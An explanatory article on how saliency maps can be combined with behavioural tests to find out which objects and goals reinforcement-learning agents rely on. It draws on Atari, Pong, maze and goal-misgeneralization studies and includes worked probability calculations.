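The derivative is −4 for every score, so the score is equally bright on every gradient map of $z$. But the probability of "right" is 0.77 when $x$ is 0.2 and 0.23 when $x$ is 0.8. Similarly, the cheese could be equally faint on two agents' maps even if only one agent usually goes to it.

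The score was bright on the Amidar saliency map, and changing the score made the agent play worse, so the map correctly highlighted something the agent used. But the map didn't show how the agent used the score, and it couldn't be used to predict which changes would do the most damage. The result is a reason to be careful about explanations drawn from saliency maps, but it isn't an example of a map missing something the agent uses.

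### Enemies in Amidar

Enemies near the player seemed to be more salient than distant ones, which suggested that the agent had learned to identify and avoid nearby enemies. To check, Atrey and colleagues recorded 1,000 frames and measured the correlation between each enemy's distance and its saliency. With object maps, the correlation was statistically significant for only two of the five enemies, and those two correlations had opposite signs. When the researchers moved enemies closer or further away, the effect of distance was close to zero.

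They report no correlation for perturbation maps either, but their tables tell a more interesting story:

| Enemy | Correlation in ordinary play | Correlation when researchers moved the enemy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.204 | −0.126 |
| 2 | −0.191 | 0.132 |
| 3 | −0.283 | −0.008 |
| 4 | −0.320 | 0.003 |
| 5 | −0.217 | 0.032 |

In ordinary play, all five enemies were more salient when they were closer to the player, and this is very unlikely to be due to chance. After the intervention, only the correlation for enemy 1 was still statistically significant. So most of the correlation between distance and saliency probably came from something else that changes with distance. Perhaps enemies tend to be close when the player is at a junction, where there is more to decide and many objects have more influence.

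The cheese could produce a similar pattern. If it were brighter on the saliency map when the mouse was nearby, that might be because those frames contained more decision squares. To test this, a researcher would have to move the cheese while keeping the mouse and walls in place.

Again, the experiment tested only part of the hypothesis. It didn't measure whether the agent avoids nearby enemies, which an agent could do well even if saliency didn't rise as enemies approached.

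### Should a learned concept keep its saliency when it moves?

The tunnel and enemy tests both use saliency to judge what the agent has learned. Atrey and colleagues state the premise behind both tests, which is too strong. They assume that because the learned representation is fixed, its relationship to saliency should stay the same when the game state changes.

Saliency measures how much something influences the current decision, and this can vary even if the agent understands the concept perfectly. Suppose, for illustration, that a Breakout agent always aims at the tunnel. Let $d$ be how far the tunnel is to the right of the spot that the ball would hit next, and let the logit of sending the ball further right, minus the logit of sending it further left, be

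$$z = 4\tanh(d)$$

This agent favours the tunnel's side wherever the tunnel is. But the function tanh rises steeply around zero and levels off at −1 and 1, so $z$ changes by 3.1 per unit of distance at $d = 0.5$ and by only 0.28 at $d = 2$. Moving the tunnel from the first distance to the second makes the agent about eleven times less sensitive to the tunnel's exact position, although it aims as well as before.

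That doesn't explain the mirrored frame, in which the ball and paddle moved too and all the distances stayed the same. A defender can answer that the network doesn't have to be symmetric. Convolutional layers detect the same pattern anywhere in the image, but the fully connected layers after them have separate weights for each position. If the agent had mostly seen tunnels on one side, it might have learned to use tunnels only there. The change in saliency would then be accurate, and the mistake would be calling the learned concept "a tunnel".

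The maze network is a clearer counterexample to the premise. When the cheese moves, the network's representation of it moves too, but the cheese seems to influence the policy less when it is far from the top right corner. Someone who compared the cheese's saliency in two positions could find a big difference and wrongly conclude that the network had never learned to detect cheese.

If an object stays salient wherever it moves, that is still good evidence that the network responds to the object itself. If its saliency changes, the agent may have learned a narrower concept, or the object may matter less in the new situation. The way to tell which explanation is right is to look at the agent's behaviour.

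### Cues that maps exposed

Greydanus and colleagues tested whether their maps could reveal an agent that plays well for the wrong reason. They added a row of "hint pixels" to the top of each frame, showing the action that a strong expert agent was most likely to take, and trained agents to imitate the expert. A control group received random hints and had to learn from the game itself. After three million frames, all the agents scored at or above human baselines, and the researchers couldn't tell the two groups apart by watching them play. The saliency maps of the two groups differed clearly in all three games tested.

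They then showed videos of two Breakout agents, one from each group, to 31 students, first without saliency maps and then with them. The students had to say which agent had the more robust strategy.

| Answer | Without maps | With maps |
|---|---|---|
| The agent that used the hints | 48.4% | 25.8% |
| The control agent | 35.5% | 58.1% |
| Can't tell | 16.1% | 16.1% |

The number of correct answers rose from 11 to 18. Before seeing the maps, 67.7 percent of students said the agent with hints mainly used the ball to make its decisions. Afterwards, the same share said it mainly used the hint pixels. This is a success, because the flaw was invisible in ordinary play. But every student saw the videos without maps first, so some of the improvement could come from watching them a second time. This was also an easy test for saliency maps, because the hints were in a fixed place and revealed the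 answer in every frame.

*Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) gives a more impressive example, because nobody had planted the cue. Saliency maps of an agent playing Sonic the Hedgehog highlighted the scoreboard and timer, which change as the agent moves through the level. The researchers then trained an agent that saw only the scoreboard, and it could still reach the target reward in training. When they blacked out the scoreboard during training, the average reward on new levels rose from 1,052 to 1,141 for one network design and from 1,130 to 1,250 for another. The standard deviation between runs was 40, so the gains are fairly convincing.

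Maps don't expose every such cue. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022) tested explanations on models trained to rely on misleading signals. It concludes that explanations can reveal a visible signal if the user already knows what to look for, but the methods it tested couldn't conclusively detect an unknown one. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a different way to measure how well explanations detect such signals, and reaches a more favorable conclusion about some methods. The disagreement matters less for a goal such as the cheese, since the researcher already knows where it is.

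### What people learn from maps and from behaviour

Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2021), in *Local and global explanations of agent behavior*, compared saliency maps with the simple alternative of showing people well-chosen clips of the agent playing. They trained three Pac-Man agents with different rewards. One received the normal reward, one was rewarded only for eating power pills, and one lost 100 points whenever a ghost caught it.

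The 133 participants, recruited online, watched short videos of each agent. Half of them saw situations picked at random from the agent's games, while for the others a program chose varied moments when the choice of action mattered a lot. About half of each group also saw saliency maps, made with a version of layer-wise relevance propagation. Participants had to pick the objects that mattered most to each agent's strategy and choose the better player from each pair of agents.

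| Videos | Score for picking objects | Correct choices between agents |
|---|---|---|
| Random situations | 1.50 | 54% |
| Random situations with maps | 0.73 | 65% |
| Important situations | 2.50 | 70% |
| Important situations with maps | 2.55 | 71% |

Showing people important situations clearly helped them pick the right objects, with or without maps. Adding maps made no statistically significant improvement on either task. With random situations, maps may have made people worse at picking objects. Huber and colleagues tested only for an improvement and got a p-value of 0.965, which corresponds to about 0.035 in a test for harm. There were also hints of a benefit, as people who saw important situations wrote somewhat better descriptions of the agents' strategies when they also had maps (p = 0.088), mainly because they noticed that the agents responded to the area around Pac-Man.

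Since the maps didn't help people identify the agents' different goals, Huber and colleagues infer that the agents "are not paying direct attention to their goals", but this doesn't follow. Fewer than a third of the participants' explanations mentioned the maps, so people may have overlooked what the maps showed. The researchers had also found that their maps hardly changed with the action they were supposed to explain, so the maps could have missed objects that affect the choice between actions.

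People who saw the important situations were better at identifying each agent's goal. If an agent reliably goes for power pills, its policy very likely depends on where they are, even if they are faint on the saliency map. Moving the pills and checking whether the agent's actions change would test this.

### Finding a cue and ruling one out

The Sonic maps were useful because a bright region gave the researchers something specific to test. A faint region suggests a much broader claim, that the agent doesn't use the cue. One state in which changing the cue alters the action probabilities is enough to show dependence, but showing that there is none requires ruling out such an effect in every relevant state and for every relevant change.

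A calculation with invented numbers shows how much this can matter. Suppose a researcher thinks it equally likely that an agent does or doesn't use a cue. If it does, the cue is bright on 60 percent of maps, and if it doesn't, on 5 percent. A bright cue then raises the probability that the agent uses it from 50 to 92 percent:

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.60}{0.5 \times 0.60 + 0.5 \times 0.05} \approx 0.92$$

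A faint cue lowers it only to 30 percent. The imbalance comes from assuming that maps miss a cue more often than they highlight an irrelevant one. The imbalance would shrink or reverse for a method that highlights every sharp edge in the image.

People can misjudge what a bright cue means even when the cue does matter. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, looked at maps of Pong agents that highlighted the agent's own paddle, the ball and the opponent's paddle, which seems a sensible way to play. When they made the opponent invisible but left it playing as usual, the agents did no better than random play. The agents had apparently learned to rely on the opponent, which is programmed to follow the ball, so the heights of its paddle and the ball have a correlation above 99 percent.

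An invisible opponent is also unfamiliar to the agents, which could explain some of the collapse, but reliance on the opponent is more likely the main cause. Delfosse and colleagues trained another type of agent whose decisions they could read as a list of rules. These rules compared the heights of the two paddles and made little use of the ball. When they removed the opponent from that agent's input and retrained it, the agent could play both versions of the game.

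This could also explain why the ball is faint in the Pong maps of Greydanus and colleagues. The ball and the opponent may be redundant cues, so both are faint even though the agent needs at least one of them. Blurring both at once would test this.

Conclusions from low saliency sometimes survive a test. In the best example, Beylier and colleagues trained agents on Breakout with four learning algorithms, ten agents for each. By the end of training, the bricks had about 60 percent of the saliency in agents trained with two of the algorithms and about 20 percent in agents trained with the other two. When the researchers changed the colour of the bricks, the first group's reward fell sharply, at times to almost nothing, while the second group played about as well as before. Changing the colours of the score and the wall, which had little saliency, had no measurable effect on any of the agents.

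They found a similar match in a version of Pong with two balls, where agents could go for only one ball at a time. The agents mostly played the more salient ball, even after the researchers swapped the balls' colours.

Comparing agents on the same object is a good design because the object's size and colour can't explain the difference between the agents. But recolouring the bricks tests only whether an agent depends on their colour. The agents with low saliency on the bricks might still respond to where the gaps are, and testing that would require removing or rearranging bricks.

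## How should saliency maps be combined with behavioural tests?

A saliency map can suggest which objects a policy responds to. To find out whether the policy depends on an object, a researcher has to change the object and see what the agent does. A map on its own is poor evidence of a goal. Towers, Du and colleagues (2025, *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*) trained one Ms. Pac-Man agent for each of four goals, which were to eat dots, to eat energy pills and ghosts, to survive, and to lose a life quickly. They showed 100 people single frames with an explanation of the agent's decision and asked which goal the agent had. With SARFA saliency maps, people were right 22.5 percent of the time, no better than the 25 percent expected from guessing, and the most popular answer was wrong for every goal.

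When people saw a short video of what the agent did in a similar situation, they were right 53 percent of the time. They still tended to confuse goals that lead to similar play. Telling such goals apart requires situations in which they lead to different actions, and researchers may have to create those situations.

### A test on one maze

Suppose the mouse is at a decision square in a 25×25 maze. The route to the top right corner starts upward, and the ten-step route to the cheese starts to the right. The saliency map is bright at the mouse and faint at the cheese, and a researcher wants to know whether the agent ignores the cheese. These numbers are invented.

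The researcher starts with a falsifiable hypothesis, and Atrey and colleagues recommend a claim form for this purpose. The vague claim "the agent ignores the cheese" becomes testable when restated as "at decision squares, removing or moving the cheese shifts less than 5 percentage points of probability between moves." The researcher should also define the goal region before looking at the map, to avoid drawing it around whatever is dark. A simple choice is the set of pixels that change when the cheese is removed from the game, about seven pixels here.

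The next step is to choose states where the goal should matter. A program can find the decision squares in 220 random mazes. The researcher can explore the maps of 20 mazes and keep the other 200 for the test, so that the hypothesis isn't tested on the mazes that suggested it. Some mazes should have the cheese near the top right corner and others far from it, since distance from the corner affected how often the agent in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* got the cheese. In other games, timing matters too. In the Pong example of Greydanus and colleagues, the ball was faint on the saliency map before the winning shot and bright after it, so a sample would need frames from both periods.

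For the maps, the most useful output compares the two competing moves. The maze network has three outputs for "right" and one for "up", so the researcher combines the three before comparing:

$$D = \log\left(e^{z_{\text{right},1}} + e^{z_{\text{right},2}} + e^{z_{\text{right},3}}\right) - z_{\text{up}} = \log\frac{\pi(\text{right})}{\pi(\text{up})}$$

A function added to every logit cancels in $D$, as it does in the difference between two single logits. Maps of the separate logits and the value function are also worth making, with at least two methods, such as gradients and blurring. If the cheese is bright on the value map but faint on the map of $D$, it may affect the estimate of future reward without affecting this choice. If it is faint with gradients but bright with blurring, the gradient may be saturated, or the blurring may also have altered a nearby wall.

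The researcher then compares the cheese with 20 floor patches of the same size, at similar distances from the mouse. Suppose the average gradient score per pixel is 0.06 at the cheese, between 0.01 and 0.09 on the floor patches, and 0.60 at the mouse. The cheese is then no brighter in the saliency map than ordinary floor, so "faint" is a fair description.

Now the researcher changes the maze and runs the network again. The last column below gives the probability that shifts between moves. If $x$ is the original image and $x'$ the changed one, this is

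$$T = \frac{1}{2}\sum_a \left| \pi(a \mid x) - \pi(a \mid x') \right|$$

where the sum covers the four directions and doing nothing, after adding up the outputs that have the same effect.

| Version of the maze | "Right" | "Up" | Other | $D$ | $T$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.69 | |
| No cheese | 0.24 | 0.66 | 0.10 | −1.01 | 0.36 |
| Cheese ten steps along the upward route | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.10 | −2.08 | 0.50 |
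| Red square in place of the cheese | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.10 | −0.69 | 0.30 |
| Original cheese, one floor patch in a new colour | 0.59 | 0.31 | 0.10 | 0.64 | 0.01 |

The hypothesis fails in this maze, because removing the cheese causes a shift of 36 percentage points, far above the limit of 5. Changing the floor patch has almost no effect, so the network isn't sensitive to just any disturbance. Removing the cheese lowers $D$ by 1.70, and replacing it with the red square lowers $D$ by 1.39. About four fifths of the cheese's effect on $D$ therefore requires something that looks like cheese, and a red object in the same place produces the rest.

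Moving the cheese to the other side has the largest effect, but it also brings the cheese closer to the top right corner, where cheese has more influence on agents of this kind. Mazes in which both positions are about equally far from the corner would remove that difference.

One maze is enough to show dependence, but not to show that there is none. If $T$ stayed below 0.05 in all 200 test mazes, the researcher could conclude with 95 percent confidence that the cheese matters at fewer than about 1.5 percent of such decision squares, because

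$$(1 - 0.015)^{200} \approx 0.05$$

The conclusion would cover only mazes generated in the same way and the changes the researcher made.

To look beyond decision squares, one can place the mouse on every free square of a maze and compare the policy with and without cheese. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* draws the policy as an arrow on each square, with the components

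$$\big(\pi(\text{right}) - \pi(\text{left}),\; \pi(\text{up}) - \pi(\text{down})\big)$$

Comparing two such pictures takes a few hundred runs of the network, and it can reveal that the cheese matters at squares nobody would have picked. The arrows lose some information, though. A mouse that goes left or right with probability 0.5 each has the same arrow as one that stays put, so it is safer to compute $T$ as well.

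### From single moves to whole episodes

Action probabilities at one square don't show where the mouse ends up. Suppose that visible cheese raises the probability of the correct move from 0.8 to 0.9 at each of three forks. The probability of getting all three right rises from 51 to 73 percent, so a modest effect on each move can make a big difference to the outcome. A large effect on one move can also make little difference, if the mouse takes a different turn but soon comes back.

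The researcher therefore runs some whole episodes with the cheese visible and others with the cheese still in the game but missing from the image, like the invisible coin in CoinRun. Suppose the mouse reaches the cheese in 310 of 500 mazes when it is visible and in 105 of 500 when it isn't. The difference is 41 percentage points, with a standard error of about 3, so visible cheese clearly attracts the mouse.

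Episodes that end at neither the cheese nor the corner need their own category. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* reports that this happens in some mazes, and counting these episodes as "went to the corner" would exaggerate the evidence for the proxy goal.

### Four combinations of map and behaviour

| | Changing the goal changes behaviour | Changing the goal doesn't change behaviour |
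|---|---|---|
| Goal bright | The policy depends on the goal, but may be pursuing it, avoiding it or using it as a landmark. | The map may show influence on something other than the choice, or the test may have missed the changes that matter. |
| Goal faint | The policy depends on the goal and the map missed it, unless the edit also changed something else. | The policy probably ignores the goal in similar states. |

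When the goal is bright on the saliency map and changing it affects behaviour, the agent could still be either pursuing the goal or avoiding it. A ghost in Pac-Man may be bright, and moving it may change the agent's route, but the agent is probably avoiding it. Moving the goal to several places and checking whether the agent follows would distinguish pursuit from avoidance.

If a goal has high saliency but removing it doesn't change the agent's behaviour, it is worth checking which output the map was computed from, since it may be the value function rather than the policy. If the map is of the right output, the behavioural test may have made the wrong change. For example, an agent might respond to an object's colour but not its exact position, so moving the object slightly would have no effect.

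In the maze above, the goal is faint on the saliency map, but editing it changes the policy's behaviour. In such cases the behavioural result should normally take precedence, because it measures dependence on the goal directly. It can still mislead if the edit makes the image so unfamiliar that the network responds to the unfamiliarity itself. The recoloured floor patch is useful as a check for this.

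The best evidence that an agent ignores a goal is low saliency on the goal together with no change in behaviour when the researcher removes it. The main exception is when another cue gives the agent the same information, so the researcher should also remove the goal and that cue together before drawing this conclusion.

### How much each result should count

A short calculation shows how far the two kinds of evidence can move an opinion. All the rates in it are illustrative. Suppose that a researcher thinks it equally likely that an agent ignores or uses a goal, and that the goal is faint in 90 percent of agents that ignore it and 40 percent of agents that use it. After a faint map, the odds that the agent ignores the goal are

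$$\frac{0.5}{0.5} \times \frac{0.90}{0.40} = 2.25$$

This is a probability of 69 percent. Next, the researcher moves the goal. Suppose that behaviour stays the same in 95 percent of agents that ignore the goal and 5 percent of agents that use it. If behaviour doesn't change, the odds become

$$2.25 \times \frac{0.95}{0.05} = 42.75$$

or a probability of 98 percent. If it does change, they become

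$$2.25 \times \frac{0.05}{0.95} \approx 0.12$$

or 11 percent. The same rates also give the results for a bright goal:

| Probability that the agent ignores the goal | Behaviour doesn't change | Behaviour changes |
|---|---|---|
| Goal faint | 98% | 11% |
| Goal bright | 76% | 1% |

The movement test multiplies or divides the odds by 19, while a faint map multiplies them by only 2.25. A researcher would need between three and four independent faint maps to match one test in which behaviour doesn't change. Several maps of the same frame are not independent, because the same saturated detector can make the goal faint on all of them.

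The calculation also assumes that the map and the movement test are independent of each other, given whether the agent uses the goal. Among agents that use the goal, those with faint maps must be no more likely than the rest to keep the same behaviour in the test. This can easily be false. If a researcher makes the map and runs the test in the same corridor, an agent that uses the goal only at forks will have a faint map and won't change its behaviour.

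In the worst case, every goal-using agent that the test misses also has a faint map. Such agents make up 5 percent of all agents that use the goal. A faint map and unchanged behaviour then give odds of

$$\frac{0.90 \times 0.95}{0.05} = 17.1$$

or about 94 percent. The movement test alone would have given 95 percent, so the map has added nothing. Making the map and running the test in different states, and covering many states with each, brings the two closer to independence.

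The 5 percent figure also applies only if the test is good. If the researcher moved the goal only while the agent was in a corridor, perhaps 80 percent of goal-using agents would carry on as before. A faint map and unchanged behaviour would then raise the probability only to 73 percent.

### Saliency by object, tied to behaviour

Beylier and colleagues give the fullest worked example of combining saliency maps with behaviour. They add up saliency by object, compare agents trained under different conditions, link the differences to behaviour, follow saliency through training, and repeat the main results with other saliency methods.

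Their score for an object comes from two passes of layer-wise relevance propagation. The first pass runs from the output to the last hidden layer, and the second from each important neuron in that layer to the pixels. For an object $o$, the score is

$$h(o) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_x \sum_k R_k(x)\, R_o^{(k)}(x)$$

where $x$ runs over $N = 50$ frames, $R_k$ is the relevance of neuron $k$ to the output, and $R_o^{(k)}$ is the relevance that neuron $k$ passes back to the object's pixels. To save time and reduce noise, they keep only the neurons that together account for 90 percent of the relevance. In agents with an actor and a critic, both use this hidden layer, so the score doesn't cleanly separate what affects the choice of action from what affects the value estimate.

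In Breakout, the agents trained with the algorithms DQN and QR-DQN had about 60 percent of their saliency on the bricks and did badly when the bricks changed colour. The agents trained with A2C and PPO had about 20 percent of their saliency there and played about as well as before. As a control, Beylier and colleagues recoloured the score display together with the wall above the bricks, which had no measurable effect on any of the agents. They recoloured both so that a similar number of pixels changed, since a change to only a few pixels might have been too small to make a difference.

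Beylier and colleagues also tested whether the replay buffer could explain the difference. DQN and QR-DQN store past moves in this buffer and train on them repeatedly, which may give more weight to rare events. When they trained DQN agents with larger buffers, the bricks' share of saliency rose from about 25 to about 60 percent, and the agents became more vulnerable to recoloured bricks. This strengthens the link between saliency and behaviour, because changing one setting in the same algorithm changed both. The evidence comes from only three agents per buffer size, and the effect was weaker for QR-DQN.

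Tracking saliency through training helps rule out the effects of an object's size and sharp edges. The 50 frames stay the same throughout, so a change in an object's saliency must come from the network's weights. In Breakout, saliency moved from the bricks and the score to the ball and the paddle before the agents' rewards improved noticeably.

The comparison of saliency methods suggests that differences between agents are more trustworthy than the percentage for any one agent. In a custom version of Pong, plain gradients, SmoothGrad and blurring each put more than 60 percent of saliency on the background. The usual profile compares objects only with one another, so an object with 20 percent of the object saliency might have less than 8 percent of the total. In Breakout, SmoothGrad gave the bricks more weight in A2C and PPO agents than the other methods did, but the bricks had especially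 high saliency in DQN and QR-DQN agents under every method.

An object's size also affects its saliency score. When Beylier and colleagues doubled the size of the ball in their Pong game, the ball's saliency was substantially higher even before training. A goal's score in an untrained network of the same design is therefore a useful baseline for its score after training.

### Two balls and four buttons

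Beylier and colleagues used a custom Pong game in which they could change which objects bring reward while keeping the picture almost the same. One version has a single ball. Another adds a second ball that brings no reward, and a third gives the agent a point for returning the second ball and takes one away for missing it. They gave 20 trained agents from each version 100 trials in which the agents could play only one of the balls. Agents rewarded for returning the second ball had higher saliency on it and mostly played it. Agents that had earned nothing for it mostly played the first ball, but they sometimes went for the second, which also kept some saliency.

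Here saliency correctly revealed a useless habit that the agents' scores might have hidden. A control with the balls' colours swapped is weaker than it sounds because, according to the appendix, the researchers trained new agents with the swapped colours before measuring saliency. This shows that a ball's colour doesn't determine how salient it becomes, but not whether a trained agent recognizes the balls by colour or by movement. Swapping the colours for an already trained agent would answer that.

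The third case is closer to the question of what low saliency on a goal shows. A simulated arm with 26 muscles has to press one of four coloured buttons, depending on the colour of a display. The agent receives an image and proprioception, which is information about the arm, such as joint angles and forces. Proprioception had more saliency than the image. Beylier and colleagues suspected that the agents had learned where the buttons were, as with muscle memory, and hardly needed to look at them.

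To check, they trained new agents with buttons that shifted randomly by 10 cm. The buttons were more salient in these agents than in those trained with fixed buttons (p = 0.009, ten agents per group). This fits the suspicion, but the researchers didn't move the buttons for the agents trained with fixed ones. Moving them would show directly whether the arm reaches for the button or for its old position.

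The two groups also differ in skill. The average score was 76.4 with fixed buttons and −4.5 with moving ones, so some of the difference in saliency might arise because the moving-button agents hadn't mastered the task. With gradient maps, the difference was in the same direction, but the statistical test was inconclusive.

The buttons still illustrate how an agent can reliably reach a goal without responding to its pixels, as long as the goal never moves. In that case, a high success rate and a map showing low saliency on the goal can both be accurate.

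### Testing hundreds of agents

We may learn little about one agent from a careful test of another trained in the same way. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem, which suggests it had learned the goal's colour and not its shape. To examine this result, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) trained over 1,000 agents in a simpler maze and tested them in over 10 million episodes (*Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*).

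Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 agents that differed only in their random seed, which sets the network's initial weights and the training mazes. They tested every agent on the same 1,000 mazes. They measured skill separately from preference, by counting the steps an agent took to reach an object. A trained agent typically took about 4 steps, while an agent moving at random took 96. An agent heading for one object may also step on the other by accident. As a baseline for this, agents heading for the yellow line stepped on an invisible object about 20 percent of the time, so Ramanauskas and Şimşek treated choosing an object 80 percent of the time as a full preference.

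Most agents preferred the yellow gem to the red line, as in the original experiment. But when the line was green, many of them preferred the line. Colour probably explains this too, although it looks like a preference for shape. Yellow pixels have high values in both the red and green channels, so an agent that detects its goal through the green channel receives nearly the same signal from a green line as from a yellow one, unlike an agent that uses the red channel.

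When the backgrounds were black, which removed other differences between the colour channels, roughly half the agents chose a red line and half chose a green line. Their choice between the two lines accounted for 56 percent of the variance in their choice between the yellow gem and the red line. The colour channel therefore explains much of the apparent preference for shape, but some agents must have learned something else.

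Separate saliency maps for red and green might have indicated which colour channel an agent used, and the choice between a red and a green line would then have tested that hypothesis. Gradient maps normally keep only the largest of the three colour derivatives at each pixel, which hides the difference between channels that mattered here.

*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* varies the training history instead of the seed. It covers 298 agents, some trained with one goal and others with two in succession. The test objects combine four colours with six shapes, which makes 24 objects and 276 pairs. Each agent played 100 episodes per pair, for a total of about 8.2 million episodes across all agents.

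They then asked whether a single score per object could summarize an agent's choices. In this model, the probability of choosing object A over object B is

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_A - s_B)}}$$

where $s_A$ and $s_B$ are the scores. If A scores 1.5 and B scores 0.5, for example, the agent should choose A 73 percent of the time. The researchers fitted the scores on three quarters of the data, and the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often in 89.7 percent of the remaining pairs. Nothing in training required such consistency, because the agents never had to choose between two rewarded objects.

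The paper also calls a feature "salient" if agents quickly come to value it during training, which is different from being bright on a saliency map. Its "saliency matrix" describes how training on one feature changes the value of others. Shapes were generally more salient than colours, and the cross ranked highest and black lowest.

Each training history has only one agent, so an odd preference in one agent could be due to its seed, given what Ramanauskas and Şimşek found about seeds. The general patterns are still credible because there are so many histories. Since the agents' preferences are known, a researcher could also compute saliency maps for all 298 and count how often an object is faint when the agent reliably chooses it and when it doesn't. Those counts could replace the invented 40 and 90 percent in the calculation above, at least for mazes of this kind.

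### What behaviour alone can miss

Even millions of episodes miss some states. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 agents to reach a white line and found exactly one competent agent that strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. A study of 20 agents would almost certainly have missed it. A single agent's rare responses can be just as hard to find among its many possible states, and a saliency map can help by highlighting an object that nobody had thought to change.

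Several goals can also fit the same behaviour. All the agents trained on the yellow line reached it efficiently, whether they used the red channel or the green one, and they behaved differently only when choosing between new objects. Saliency maps don't always narrow down the explanations either. In the maps of the Pong agents that Delfosse and colleagues studied, the ball and both paddles were bright, which is compatible with following the ball or following the opponent. Deciding between such explanations requires testing the agent in a situation where they predict different moves.

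The most common mistake is an edit that changes more than the goal. When Ramanauskas and Şimşek checked the original colour test, they found that shrinking the image to the agent's 64×64 pixels made the line objects invisible about half the time, but the gem only about 20 percent of the time. The two yellows also differed slightly. An agent might therefore have gone for the gem because the line was missing from its input. To find out whether the original result held, the researchers redrew the objects without these differences, and the first agent they trained showed the same preference.

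Delfosse and colleagues built one version of Pong with an invisible opponent and another in which the opponent stays visible but stands still after returning the ball. The second is a cleaner test of whether the agent relies on the opponent's movement, because each frame looks much like one from the ordinary game.

Overwriting a network's activations, as in the resampling experiments on the maze agent, avoids strange images but may change other information that those activations carry. Atrey and colleagues warn that repeated changes to the game would not work well for agents with memory, which may retain information from before or during an earlier change. Starting a new episode for each change reduces this problem.

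Every edit has side effects, so it helps to use several edits whose side effects differ. Removing the cheese produces an image without any cheese, moving it changes the length of the route, and replacing it introduces an unfamiliar object. If all three make the mouse less likely to take the original route, the cheese itself is the most plausible common cause.
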